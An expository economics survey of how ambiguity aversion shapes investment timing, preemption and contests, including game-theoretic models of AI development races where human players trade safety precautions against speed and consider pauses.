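Beauchêne finds that the competitive threat matters more overall when an innovation takes business from the other firm, as when two firms sell products of different quality. Greater ambiguity aversion then leads firms to pursue more projects. It can raise investment in incremental projects and lower it in some radical ones. Risk aversion reduces innovation throughout, because it makes the profits from success less attractive without making the threat from the rival worse.

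These results concern whether firms invest and how much, so they do not directly contradict Hellmann and Thijssen's results on timing. In both papers the ambiguity is about the market. The firms respond differently because in Beauchêne's model the firm that holds back is also exposed to that ambiguity.

### A rival with an unknown cost

Neither paper has a player who is unsure of the rival's strength. The closest model of timing, in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999; journal version 2003), is Bayesian. Two firms can invest in the same growing market, and the first to invest takes all of it. Each knows its own cost but only the probability distribution of the other's. A firm with a low cost invests when the market is smaller, so a strong rival moves early.

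Each firm learns as it waits. Whenever the market reaches a new high and the rival still has not invested, the firm can rule out the lowest costs that the rival might have had. The firm invests when the market size reaches

*x* = (β + *h*)/(β + *h* − 1) · *k*(*r* − μ),

where *k* is its own cost. As in the war of attrition, *h* is a hazard rate, here the percentage chance that the rival invests as the market grows by 1 per cent to a new high. If *h* is zero, this is the lone firm's rule. As *h* rises, the premium for waiting shrinks, and in the limit the firm invests as soon as it breaks even.

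Lambrecht and Perraudin give an example with no growth on average, a volatility of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 2.5 per cent. Costs follow a Pareto distribution, which has a constant hazard rate. The table shows the market size at which a firm invests, as a multiple of its break-even size, and the firm's average value relative to that of the same firm without a rival.

| Hazard rate | Invests at this multiple of break-even | Value compared with no rival |
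|---|---|---|
| No rival | 1.56 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.30 | 41% |
| 3 | 1.21 | 26% |
| 6 | 1.13 | 15% |
| 24 | 1.04 | 4% |

A maxmin firm is easy to add to this model, although Lambrecht and Perraudin do not add one. The rival affects the firm only by investing first, so the worst prior is the one that makes the rival most likely to do so. A firm that thinks the hazard rate is between 1.5 and 6 therefore acts as if it were 6, and invests at 1.13 times break-even. Any Bayesian firm whose hazard rate lies inside that range invests later.

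If both firms are maxmin players, both invest at 1.13 times break-even. Their fears do not compound to lower this threshold further, because with a Pareto distribution the hazard rate stays the same when every type of rival moves earlier by the same proportion. Fears do not compound in the lottery contest either.

Suppose the rival could move at any moment, at a constant yearly rate that does not depend on the size of the market. Lambrecht and Perraudin point out that a higher rate always makes the firm invest sooner. The rate adds to the firm's discount rate, as in Loury's patent race. With the numbers above, the firm invests at 1.22 times break-even if the rate is 0.1, and at 1.10 times if it is 0.5. A maxmin firm that considers any rate from 0 to 0.5 possible also invests at 1.10 times break-even.

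If the firm can set no upper limit on the rate, its worst case is that the rival moves in the next instant. Waiting is then worth nothing to it, so it invests as soon as it breaks even. If the investment costs 100 and there is actually no rival, the firm gives up a chance to wait that is worth about 16.

These results assume that the second firm gets nothing. Dehghani (2018), in *Strategic Investment under Incomplete Information*, studies hidden investment costs when the second firm also profits. When the first mover gains more than the second, some cases have exactly one equilibrium in which both firms follow the same plan. When the second mover gains more, there is a class of such equilibria, so it is harder to predict when either firm will invest.

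### Preemption when everyone shares the disaster

Being second can also be worse than getting nothing. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first circulated in December 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Deployment may cause a disaster that harms both players equally, whoever deploys, whereas racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model put at risk the profits a firm already had.

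Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying and π the probability that the technology is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The player who deploys first expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. The possible disaster lowers both payoffs equally, so a player prefers to go first whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose that deploying costs 10, the disaster would cost each player 100, and the technology is safe with probability 80 per cent. A player wants to deploy first once the prize is worth 12.5. But the player's expected payoff from deploying is negative until the prize is worth 37.5, and the two players' combined expected payoff is negative until the prize is worth 62.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". If the disaster would cost each player 200, the region extends to 62.5, but players still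 want to deploy first once the prize is worth 12.5.

The disaster drops out only because Tan assumes that a player who holds back will see its rival deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. Tan argues informally that players hurry because they do not know how close the rival is. The model can be extended slightly to include this doubt. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys now if the player does not, and suppose that if neither deploys, both get zero. Waiting is then worth −*q*(1 − π)*D*, and the player deploys when *V* exceeds

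(*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*)/π.

With the numbers above, the player deploys at 37.5 if it is sure the rival will wait, at 25 if it thinks the rival is equally likely to deploy or wait, and at 12.5 if it is sure the rival will deploy. The value of deploying does not depend on *q*, but waiting is worst when *q* is highest. A maxmin player who knows nothing about the rival's plans therefore deploys at 12.5. Two such players could both deploy at a loss, although each would have preferred that neither did.

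Doubt about the rival's competence has a similar effect. Tan shows that a player deploys even earlier if it thinks its own technology is safer than its rival's, because it also wants to prevent the rival's deployment. If the player's technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's has a 75 per cent chance, the player deploys once the prize is worth 6.25. If the rival's chance is 70 per cent, the player deploys even if the prize is worth nothing. A maxmin player uses the lowest probability it thinks possible that the rival's technology is safe, so it may rush to deploy against a rival who is just as careful.

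Doubt about the safety of a technology that both players share delays investment instead. If the chance that it is safe could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, the maxmin player uses 50 per cent whether it leads or follows. The disaster still cancels out of the comparison between leading and following, but the prize now looks less likely, so the player waits until the prize is worth 20.

Tan proposes two ways to slow the race. One is a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys. In the example, if that player would lose an extra 200 in a disaster, players wait to deploy until the prize is worth 62.5. The other is to share the prize. Giving the second player 40 per cent has the same effect, because there is then less to gain from being first.

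### When both the market and the rival are in doubt

A real firm may be unsure both how fast the market will grow and when its rival will move. The table combines these two uncertainties for a firm that loses everything if its rival moves first. As in the earlier examples, the investment costs 100, and the discount rate and volatility are each 10 per cent. Without ambiguity, growth is 4 per cent and the rival's arrival rate is 0.1 a year. With ambiguity, the firm considers a range of growth rates from −1 to 9 per cent, a range of arrival rates from 0 to 0.5 a year, or both.

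| What the firm doubts | Yearly profit at which it invests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Only the rival's timing | 6.9 |
| Only the market's growth | 12.6 |
| Both | 12.0 |

Doubt about the rival makes a firm invest earlier and doubt about the market makes it invest later, but the first effect is limited. Doubt about the rival can at most remove the premium for waiting, while doubt about the market raises the break-even profit itself, from 6 to 11 in this example. A firm will not invest below break-even just to preempt a rival. So even if it set no limit on how soon the rival might move, it would still wait until profit reached 11, which is later than a firm with no doubts would invest.

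This limit holds because a firm that lets its rival go first loses only an opportunity. If the rival's success would also take away what the firm already has, as in Beauchêne's model, or expose it to a disaster, as in Tan's, fear of the rival can make the firm invest even at a loss, because holding back can be worse. The case for ambiguity making players move earlier is therefore strongest when they know roughly what the prize is worth, do not know how close the rival is, and would be harmed by the rival's success.

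## Does fear of a strong rival cut investment in safety?

If precautions slow a player down, fear of a strong rival may lead it to drop them. No published race model appears to combine maxmin players with a choice of safety. Tan comes closest, but the players there choose when to deploy a technology and cannot make it safer, and the ambiguity concerns what a misaligned AI would do, not the rival's strength. The worked examples below therefore add maxmin players to a published Bayesian model. In most cases these players cut safety, often by a lot, and each player's fear reinforces the other's, which did not happen in the lottery contest.

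### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016, introduced a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

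A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, η, is how much a team loses when a rival wins safely instead of it. A team with η = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with η = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams each know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, where η is the level of enmity. If η is 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.33, and a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses full safety. Weak teams choose less safety because they would otherwise have little chance of winning.

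In this version the best score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, and each state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*, its capability minus its safety. State *i* wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ))).

The parameter *m* is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 10, a lead of 0.1 gives a 73 per cent chance and a lead of 0.3 gives 95 per cent. State *i* expects a payoff of

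*s*ᵢ · *P* + (1 − η) · *s*ⱼ · (1 − *P*).

### The best response

Suppose a state cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by *mP*(1 − *P*)ε, and each time this turns a defeat into a victory, the state gains *s*ᵢ − (1 − η)*s*ⱼ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the state wins, so the expected cost is *P*ε. At the best level of safety the gain equals the cost, which gives

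*s*ᵢ = (1 − η)*s*ⱼ + 1/(*m*(1 − *P*)),

or full safety if the right-hand side exceeds 1. Since *P* itself depends on *s*ᵢ, the equation needs a numerical solution. The table gives the solutions for a state with a capability of 1, when decisiveness is 10, enmity is 0.5 and the rival's safety is 0.5.

| Rival's capability | Best safety level | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 83% | 0.74 |
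| 1 | 0.48 | 56% | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 3% | 0.25 |

In this model, a stronger rival always lowers a player's safety, however far ahead the rival is. There is no discouragement effect. In a lottery contest, a player's extra effort is spent whether it wins or loses, so it stops trying when it has little chance. In this model, a player bears the loss from cutting corners only if it wins. A tiny chance of winning therefore shrinks both the expected gain and the expected loss from cutting corners, and *P* cancels out of the comparison. In the first-price auction, players also paid only if they won, and maxmin players competed harder there too.

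The effect is strong only in decisive races. If *m* is 2 instead of 10, safety levels against the same three rivals are 1, 0.95 and 0.84. Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was soon spending heavily on speed.

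### Maxmin and Bayesian safety

Suppose the rival's capability is either 0.5 or 1.5. A maxmin player who does not know the odds plans for the stronger rival and chooses a safety level of 0.35. A Bayesian who thinks the two equally likely chooses 0.84, almost exactly what it would choose if it knew the rival was weak. The Bayesian's safety level matters only when it wins, and it nearly always loses to the strong rival, so it plans for the weak one.

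This caution raises the maxmin player's payoff from 0.250 to 0.253 against the strong rival but lowers it from 0.74 to 0.35 against the weak one. If the odds are even, the maxmin player's expected payoff is 0.30 and the Bayesian's is 0.50. In the lottery contest, worst-case beliefs changed a player's effort a lot but its payoff only slightly. Here they can lower the payoff substantially and also put the rival at greater risk. If the rival turns out to be weak, the chance of a disaster that harms both players is 65 per cent with a maxmin player and 22 per cent with the Bayesian.

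### When both sides fear the strongest rival

These figures hold the rival's safety at 0.5, but a real rival would respond. Suppose that each player has a capability of either 1.5 (strong) or 1 (weak), and neither knows the odds of the other's type. A strong maxmin player plans for a rival exactly like itself, against which it would win half the time. Setting *P* = ½ and *s*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ in the best-response formula gives

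*s* = 2/(*m*η),

which is 0.40 in the example. The strong player's own capability does not appear in this formula. Even if it is far ahead, it takes no more care than if the race were level. A weak player also plans for a strong rival, and chooses 0.30.

The next table compares this equilibrium with the one for Bayesians who know that half of all players are strong. The middle column shows what a single maxmin player would do if everyone else remained Bayesian.

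| Player's type | Everyone Bayesian | One maxmin player among Bayesians | Everyone maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Weak | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

A strong player's safety falls from 0.65 to 0.40, but its own fear accounts for only 0.07 of the drop. Most of the rest happens because the rivals it fears become less careful too. The average chance of disaster rises from 37 per cent when everyone is Bayesian to 63 per cent when everyone is maxmin.

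The players' fears reinforce each other because each player's best level of safety rises and falls with the other's. A careless rival is faster, and it also makes defeat worth less, so winning matters more. If the rival cuts its safety by a small amount, the player cuts its own by a fraction 1 − η(1 − *P*) of that amount, which is three quarters for equal players with an enmity of 0.5. Because the fraction is below 1, each round of cuts is smaller than the last and the process settles, but a small initial fear can still grow to about four times its size.

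As *m* grows, the race approaches perfect decisiveness and 2/(*m*η) falls to zero, so in the limit the strongest maxmin players take no precautions. By contrast, in the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues found for that limit, a Bayesian player with the highest capability in the example takes full precautions.

Doubt about the number of rivals has a similar effect. The best-response formula still holds against several identical rivals, and *P* falls as their number grows. With a decisiveness of 10, four such rivals are equivalent to one rival whose capability is 0.14 higher. If *n* players are known to be equally strong, each chooses a safety level of *n*/((*n* − 1)*m*η), which is 0.40 for two players and 0.25 for five. Fear of many strong rivals makes a player less careful here, whereas in a lottery contest it makes the player give up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach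 a related result without ambiguity in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed.

The strongest type chooses a safety level of 2/(*m*η), so its safety is inversely proportional to enmity. One proposal for lowering enmity is a windfall clause, under which AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. The winner then keeps less, so the loser has less to envy. Suppose firms pledge half of the prize to causes they mostly approve of, so that seeing the money go there is only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.5 then falls to 0.28.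 In the two-type example, this would raise a strong maxmin player's safety from 0.40 to 0.72, as high as a strong Bayesian's without the clause.

### When the strongest rival is not the one to fear

If every possible rival is equally careful, the strongest one is always the worst case. This is because losing to any of them gives the same payoff, (1 − η)*s*ⱼ, and a player never makes its own technology so unsafe that it would rather lose. But strong rivals are often more careful, as in both Bayesian equilibria above. A player with low enmity may then prefer a strong, careful rival to a weaker, reckless one.

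Suppose enmity is only 0.2 and the player's capability is 1. One possible rival has capability 1.5 and safety level 0.9, and the other has capability 1 and safety level 0.2. Losing to the stronger, more careful rival is worth 0.72 to the player, while losing to the reckless one is worth 0.16. If the player knew it faced the stronger rival, it would choose a safety level of 0.82, since defeat would be almost as good as victory. The maxmin player plans for the reckless rival and chooses 0.30.

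A weak rival can be the worst case even when enmity is not low. In the two-type Bayesian equilibrium, where enmity is 0.5, a weak player expects a payoff of 0.37 against a strong rival and 0.32 against another weak one. This is why the lone weak maxmin player in the table hardly changed its behaviour. But at an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing no matter how careful the winner is, so the strongest rival is always the worst.

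Doubt about a rival's precautions can reduce a player's safety even more than doubt about the rival's capability. In the original example, a player with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.48 against an equally capable rival whose safety is 0.5. If it fears that this rival takes no precautions, it chooses 0.13. A maxmin player therefore needs reassurance about its rival's precautions as well as its capability.

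### When the loser can cause the disaster

The absence of a discouragement effect depends on the strong assumption that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. But a state that loses a race for a biological weapon may have leaked a pathogen from its laboratory during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore extend their model so that overall safety is a weighted average of both sides' choices, with a weight γ on the winner's. In this version, a player that cuts corners raises the risk of disaster even if it loses.

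Putting a small weight on the loser brings discouragement back. The next table repeats the first example, with a capability of 1 against a rival whose safety is 0.5.

| Rival's capability | Only the winner's safety counts | Loser's safety has a weight of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 1 |

Against the strongest rival, the player can hardly win, but it gets some value from the rival's victory, and its own carelessness could still spoil that. So it gives up the race and takes full precautions. A maxmin player that considers all three rivals possible does the same, though it would have chosen a safety level of 0.35 if only the winner's safety counted. Fear of a slightly stronger rival lowers safety, but fear of an unbeatable one raises it, much as fear raised and then lowered effort in the lottery contest.

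This does not make such races safer overall. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disasters become more likely as the loser's share of responsibility grows, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. The most dangerous players are then those of moderately high capability, rather than the weakest, because they have enough hope of winning to cut corners. At an enmity of 1, a player with no hope of winning has no reason to protect its rival's victory, so discouragement disappears again.

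*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a similar pattern in a race that unfolds over time. In each period, players can use what they have already built or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that has low capability or is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard that is highly hostile and not far behind cuts corners to gamble for the lead. So a maxmin player that cannot rule out being slightly behind a bitter enemy would have reason to gamble, while one that fears being too far behind to catch up would have reason to wait.

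### Fear of the technology

So far, a player who took no precautions was certain to cause a disaster if it won. In reality, nobody may know how dangerous the technology is. Suppose that a winner with a safety level of *s* causes a disaster with probability λ(1 − *s*), where λ is the danger of the technology without any precautions. Victory is then worth 1 − λ(1 − *s*ᵢ), and defeat is worth (1 − η)(1 − λ(1 − *s*ⱼ)). Repeating the earlier calculation gives

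*s*ᵢ = (1 − η)*s*ⱼ + 1/(*m*(1 − *P*)) − η(1 − λ)/λ.

The new term lowers safety whenever λ is below 1, because a careless winner may avoid harm by luck and each unit of safety prevents less harm. A higher λ lowers the payoff from every choice, so the maxmin player plans for the most dangerous technology it thinks possible, which makes it more careful.

In the table's first case, the player is sure that λ is 0.6 and that its rival's capability is 1, equal to its own. In the other cases, the player fears that the rival's capability could be as high as 1.5, that λ could be as high as 1, or both. The rival's safety is again fixed at 0.5.

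| What the player doubts | Rival it plans for | λ it plans for | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Only the rival's strength | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Only the technology's danger | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1 | 0.35 |

The effects of ambiguity about the rival and ambiguity about the technology nearly cancel in this example, but with different numbers either could be larger. Investment timing involved a similar opposition, since fear of the rival led firms to invest sooner and fear of the market led them to wait.

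Fear of the technology has a larger effect when the rival responds. If two players are certain that they are equally strong and that λ is 0.6, neither takes any precautions, because each one's carelessness encourages the other's. If both plan for a λ of 1 instead, each chooses a precaution level of 0.40. If λ is actually 0.6, this reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 36 per cent.

Both fears were present in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some remained worried until after the first test in 1945. The Americans also did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would not have helped the bomb along if he had known the Germans would fail. But fear of the rival cannot explain all the risks the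 project took. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing a later book by Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn experiments, note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

### Disasters worse than defeat

In these models, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory, even for a player with the highest possible enmity. If disaster could mean human extinction, that assumption is too mild. Suppose a disaster costs each player *C*, measured in units of the prize. With λ back at 1, the best response becomes

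*s*ᵢ = (1 − η/(1 + *C*))*s*ⱼ + 1/(*m*(1 − *P*)).

A higher disaster cost *C* therefore has exactly the same effect as lower enmity, because who wins matters less when losing the race is mild compared with a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that expected safety never falls as the average cost of a disaster rises. In the two-type example, the strongest players choose a safety level of 0.40 if *C* is 0, and full safety once *C* reaches 1.5. A maxmin player plans for the highest *C* it thinks possible, so two strong players who cannot rule out a *C* of 1.5 take full precautions, even though each also assumes that its rival is as strong as it could be.

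A similar result holds when firms choose their speed continuously. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and firms risk a shared disaster whenever the most advanced technology gets ahead of it. Racing is the only equilibrium if the danger is low, and keeping pace with safety research is the only equilibrium if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria.

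Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both race and by 10 per cent if both keep pace with safety. If getting ahead of safety brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by slowing down when that risk is above 10 per cent a year. If they do not know the risk, maxmin firms act as if it were the highest they think possible, because a higher risk never benefits either of them. This favours restraint. Doubt about the rival's progress has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

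### Pausing the race for superintelligence

The same two fears affect whether states would agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Two states each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The 15 per cent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's loss from a catastrophe is *C* times the value of a safe victory, and *C* can be greater than 1.

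The chance of winning follows a logistic formula like the one above, and a state gains an advantage by racing while its rival pauses. In the "informed enemies" case, a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning, and a state that loses the race without a catastrophe gets nothing. The formulas for this case give the loss from a catastrophe above which a state prefers to pause.

| State's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses if its rival races |
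|---|---|---|
| 73% | *C* above 0.4 | *C* above 4.3 |
| 50% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 27% | *C* above 2.8 | *C* above 13.4 |

Two evenly matched states therefore race if *C* is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each state wants to do whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust. If one state has a large lead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. When the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, this happens if *C* is between 1.0 and 3.7.

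Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how far apart they are. They conjecture that more uncertainty about this would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Their formulas support the conjecture for a Bayesian. Suppose a state thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 27 or 73 per cent. If its rival pauses, it pauses too once *C* is above 1.4, compared with 1.6 if it knew that the two were level. Racing adds most to its chance of winning when it is behind, but racing also makes a dangerous win more likely, and on average the extra danger matters more.

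The conjecture fails for a maxmin state. If the state does not know the odds of being ahead or behind, it plans for being behind and pauses only if the cost *C* is above 2.8. Two evenly matched states could each believe they were behind and race at a cost of 2, though they could have sustained a pause if they had known they were level. But if they also could not rule out a cost of 4, both would be willing to pause.

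Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly take the cost of losing control seriously, citing public statements by AI researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This evidence suggests that concern has grown, but it does not give a value for *C*. A poll in which 61 per cent of Americans see AI as a threat to humanity cannot show whether a government puts the cost at 1 or 5, and in the example that difference decides whether a state that fears it is behind would join a pause.

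## Does learning the rival's true strength calm the race?

When two evenly matched Bayesian players race because each fears it is behind, learning the other's true strength can make the race safer or more dangerous. Maxmin players in the safety race usually become more careful, because they had already assumed the worst about the rival's strength. In a contest of effort, the information can raise or lower effort. It also does little to calm a player who is mainly unsure whether its rival would ever stop.

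### Bayesian players

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three versions of their race model. With no information, a state knows neither its own capability nor its rival's. With private information it knows only its own, and with public information it knows both.

The race with no information is always at least as safe as the race with private information. A state that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners, while one that does not know where it stands holds back because it cannot tell whether cutting corners would help or harm it.

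Public information about strength may make the race safer or more dangerous. If states learn that they are far apart, the leader can take precautions and the laggard has little to gain from dropping its own. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety sharply to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In a numerical example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. Evenly matched rivals who know each other's strength respond strongly to decisiveness because small differences determine the outcome, while rivals who don't know it plan for a range of opponents and adjust more slowly.

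In the simplest case, the better performer always wins. The leader's safety level is then the gap in capability divided by enmity, capped at 1, and the laggard's is the leader's level multiplied by (1 − enmity). With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives safety levels of 0.10 for the leader and 0.01 for the laggard, and a gap of 0.9 gives 1 and 0.1.

In this limit the chance of disaster also depends on the range of possible capabilities. If capabilities lie between 0 and 1, it is 63 per cent with public information and 65 per cent with private. If they lie between 0 and 3, it is 27 per cent with public information and 13 per cent with private. The danger comes from the two states being close in capability when information is public and from both being weak when it is private, and the chance that both are weak falls much faster as the range widens.

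Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when decisiveness is low, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

### What verified news does to a maxmin player

The player from the last section has a capability of 1, and its rival has a safety level of 0.5 and a capability of either 0.5 or 1.5. Decisiveness is 10 and enmity is 0.5. The maxmin player plans for the strong rival and chooses a safety level of 0.35. If it learns that the rival is strong, it keeps that level. If it learns that the rival is weak, it raises its safety level to 0.84.

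A Bayesian who thinks the rival is equally likely to be weak or strong starts with a safety level of 0.84. Learning that the rival is weak leaves that level unchanged, while learning that the rival is strong cuts it to 0.35. Verified news can therefore only lower the Bayesian's safety, whereas it can only raise the maxmin player's.

But the argument also has to hold when the rival reacts. For the earlier race, in which each player has a capability of 1.5 (strong) or 1 (weak), the table compares maxmin players who know only their own strength with players who know both. Once everyone knows both strengths, no ambiguity remains, so maxmin players and Bayesians behave alike.

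| Pair | Safety, maxmin, rival's strength hidden | Safety, both strengths public |
|---|---|---|
| Strong against strong | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Strong against weak | 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.91 and 0.57 |
| Weak against weak | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.40 |

No player becomes less careful after learning its rival's true strength. A strong player takes more care when it learns that its rival is weak. The weak player, now facing a slower and safer opponent, takes more care too, because in this model a player is more careful when its rival is.

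When strengths were hidden, Bayesians who knew that half of all players are strong chose safety levels of 0.72 and 0.43. Disclosure therefore cuts safety sharply when two strong players meet and raises it when a strong player meets a weak one. The next table gives the average chance of disaster. Its first row uses the no-information version of the race, in which a maxmin player fears both that it is weak and that its rival is strong.

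| What each player knows | Bayesian | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strength | 22% | 80% |
| Its own strength | 37% | 63% |
| Both strengths | 37% | 37% |

In this example, ignorance is the safest condition for Bayesians and by far the most dangerous for maxmin players. The last two Bayesian figures tie only because of the numbers chosen, but the direction of the maxmin column doesn't depend on them. However decisive the race, two players who learn that they are level choose the same safety level that strong maxmin players already choose without knowing their rival's strength.

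### When news makes a cautious player less careful

The argument holds only if players are least careful when they face the strongest rival. This condition fails when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. In the last section's example, where the loser's safety had a weight of 25 per cent, a player who feared an unbeatable rival gave up and took full precautions. If that player learns that the rival is only its equal, it rejoins the race and cuts its safety from 1 to 0.45.

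The argument also depends on the truth lying within the range the player had considered. Suppose the player thought the rival's capability was at most 1 and chose a safety level of 0.48. If it learns that a capability of 1.5 is possible, its safety level falls to 0.35. Something like this happened when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. American officials had known of the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had given the American one low priority. After the launch he made it a priority, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

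Finally, the news must be reliable. Suppose a player knows that the rival is equally likely to have a capability of 0.5 or 1.5. Like the Bayesian above, it chooses a safety level of 0.84. An informant then reports that the rival is weak. The informant is either honest or a double agent who always lies, and the player cannot assign a probability to either case. The rival is weak if the informant is honest and strong if not. The player now regards every probability of a strong rival from 0 to 1 as possible, so it plans for a strong rival and cuts its safety level to 0.35.

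A report that the rival is strong would have had the same effect. The player's method of revising beliefs doesn't matter either, because an honest informant and a liar were equally likely to send either report, so neither report rules out either type of informant. Under the player's original beliefs, its expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.30, so it would have done better not to read the report.

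### News in a contest of effort

In the lottery contest, learning what the rival will spend can raise or lower a maxmin player's effort. With a prize of 100, a player who thinks its rival will spend either 9 or 25 assumes 25 and spends 25 itself. If it learns that the rival will spend 9, it cuts back to 21. A player who thinks the rival will spend either 9 or 64 assumes 64 and is discouraged, so it spends only 16. If it learns that the rival will spend 9, it raises its spending to 21.

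The pattern holds when both sides respond. The next table uses the earlier contest, in which a unit of effort costs a strong player 1 and a weak player 2.25.

| Pair | Effort, maxmin, rival's strength hidden | Effort, both strengths public |
|---|---|---|
| Strong against strong | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| Strong against weak | 25 and 8.3 | 21.3 and 9.5 |
| Weak against weak | 8.3 and 8.3 | 11.1 and 11.1 |

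Disclosure leaves average effort at 16.7 when half of all players are strong. When only a tenth are strong, it raises average effort from 10.0 to 12.0, because many weak players learn that their rival is also weak and stop holding back. When nine tenths are strong, average effort falls slightly, from 23.3 to 23.1.

*Information Sharing in Contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2015) studies contests in which a little extra effort nearly always decides the winner. It finds that sharing information lowers firms' expected effort when each firm's value for winning is independent of the other's, but raises it when the prize is worth the same to both and each knows only part of its value.

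The all-pay auction with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 fits the independent case. Bayesian players who do not know each other's values spend 0.167 on average, and players who do know them spend 0.139. The maxmin players whose worst case is the stronger of two random rivals also spend 0.167, so disclosure would lower their spending too. Those whose worst case is the strongest of four are so discouraged that they spend only 0.133, and disclosure would raise their spending slightly.

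Organisers and contestants tend to disagree about whether information should be private or public. Ludwig (2011), in *Contests: A comparison of timing and information structures*, finds that an organiser who wants as much effort as possible prefers private information, while the contestants prefer public information. Rieck (2010), in *Information Disclosure in Innovation Contests*, likewise finds that research firms expect higher profits when everyone can see their progress.

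### Who gains from secrecy?

A player wants its rival to spend less, so it wants to look like the kind of opponent against which the rival would spend least. Denter and Sisak (2010), in *Where Ignorance is Bliss, ’tis Folly to be Wise*, study this in a lottery contest where everyone knows how much A values the prize but only B knows whether B's own value is low or high. Players compete hardest when their values are similar, so looking strong discourages a rival with a much lower value but makes one with a similar value spend more.

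Suppose B's value is 25 or 100 with equal odds. The table gives A's effort when A's value is 36, close to a weak B's, and when it is 81, close to a strong B's. The maxmin case is an addition to the model.

| A's value | B's value hidden, Bayesian A | B's value hidden, maxmin A | B reveals 25 | B reveals 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 81 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 20.0 |

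If A is Bayesian, a strong B gains by revealing its strength to a weaker A, who then reduces its effort, and by hiding it from a stronger A, who would otherwise fight harder. A weak B prefers the reverse. Denter and Sisak prove that if B must commit to disclosure or secrecy before it learns its own value, it prefers disclosure when A's value is below the geometric mean of B's two possible values, here 50, and secrecy when A's value is above it. This matches what the strong type wants, because that type has more to win.

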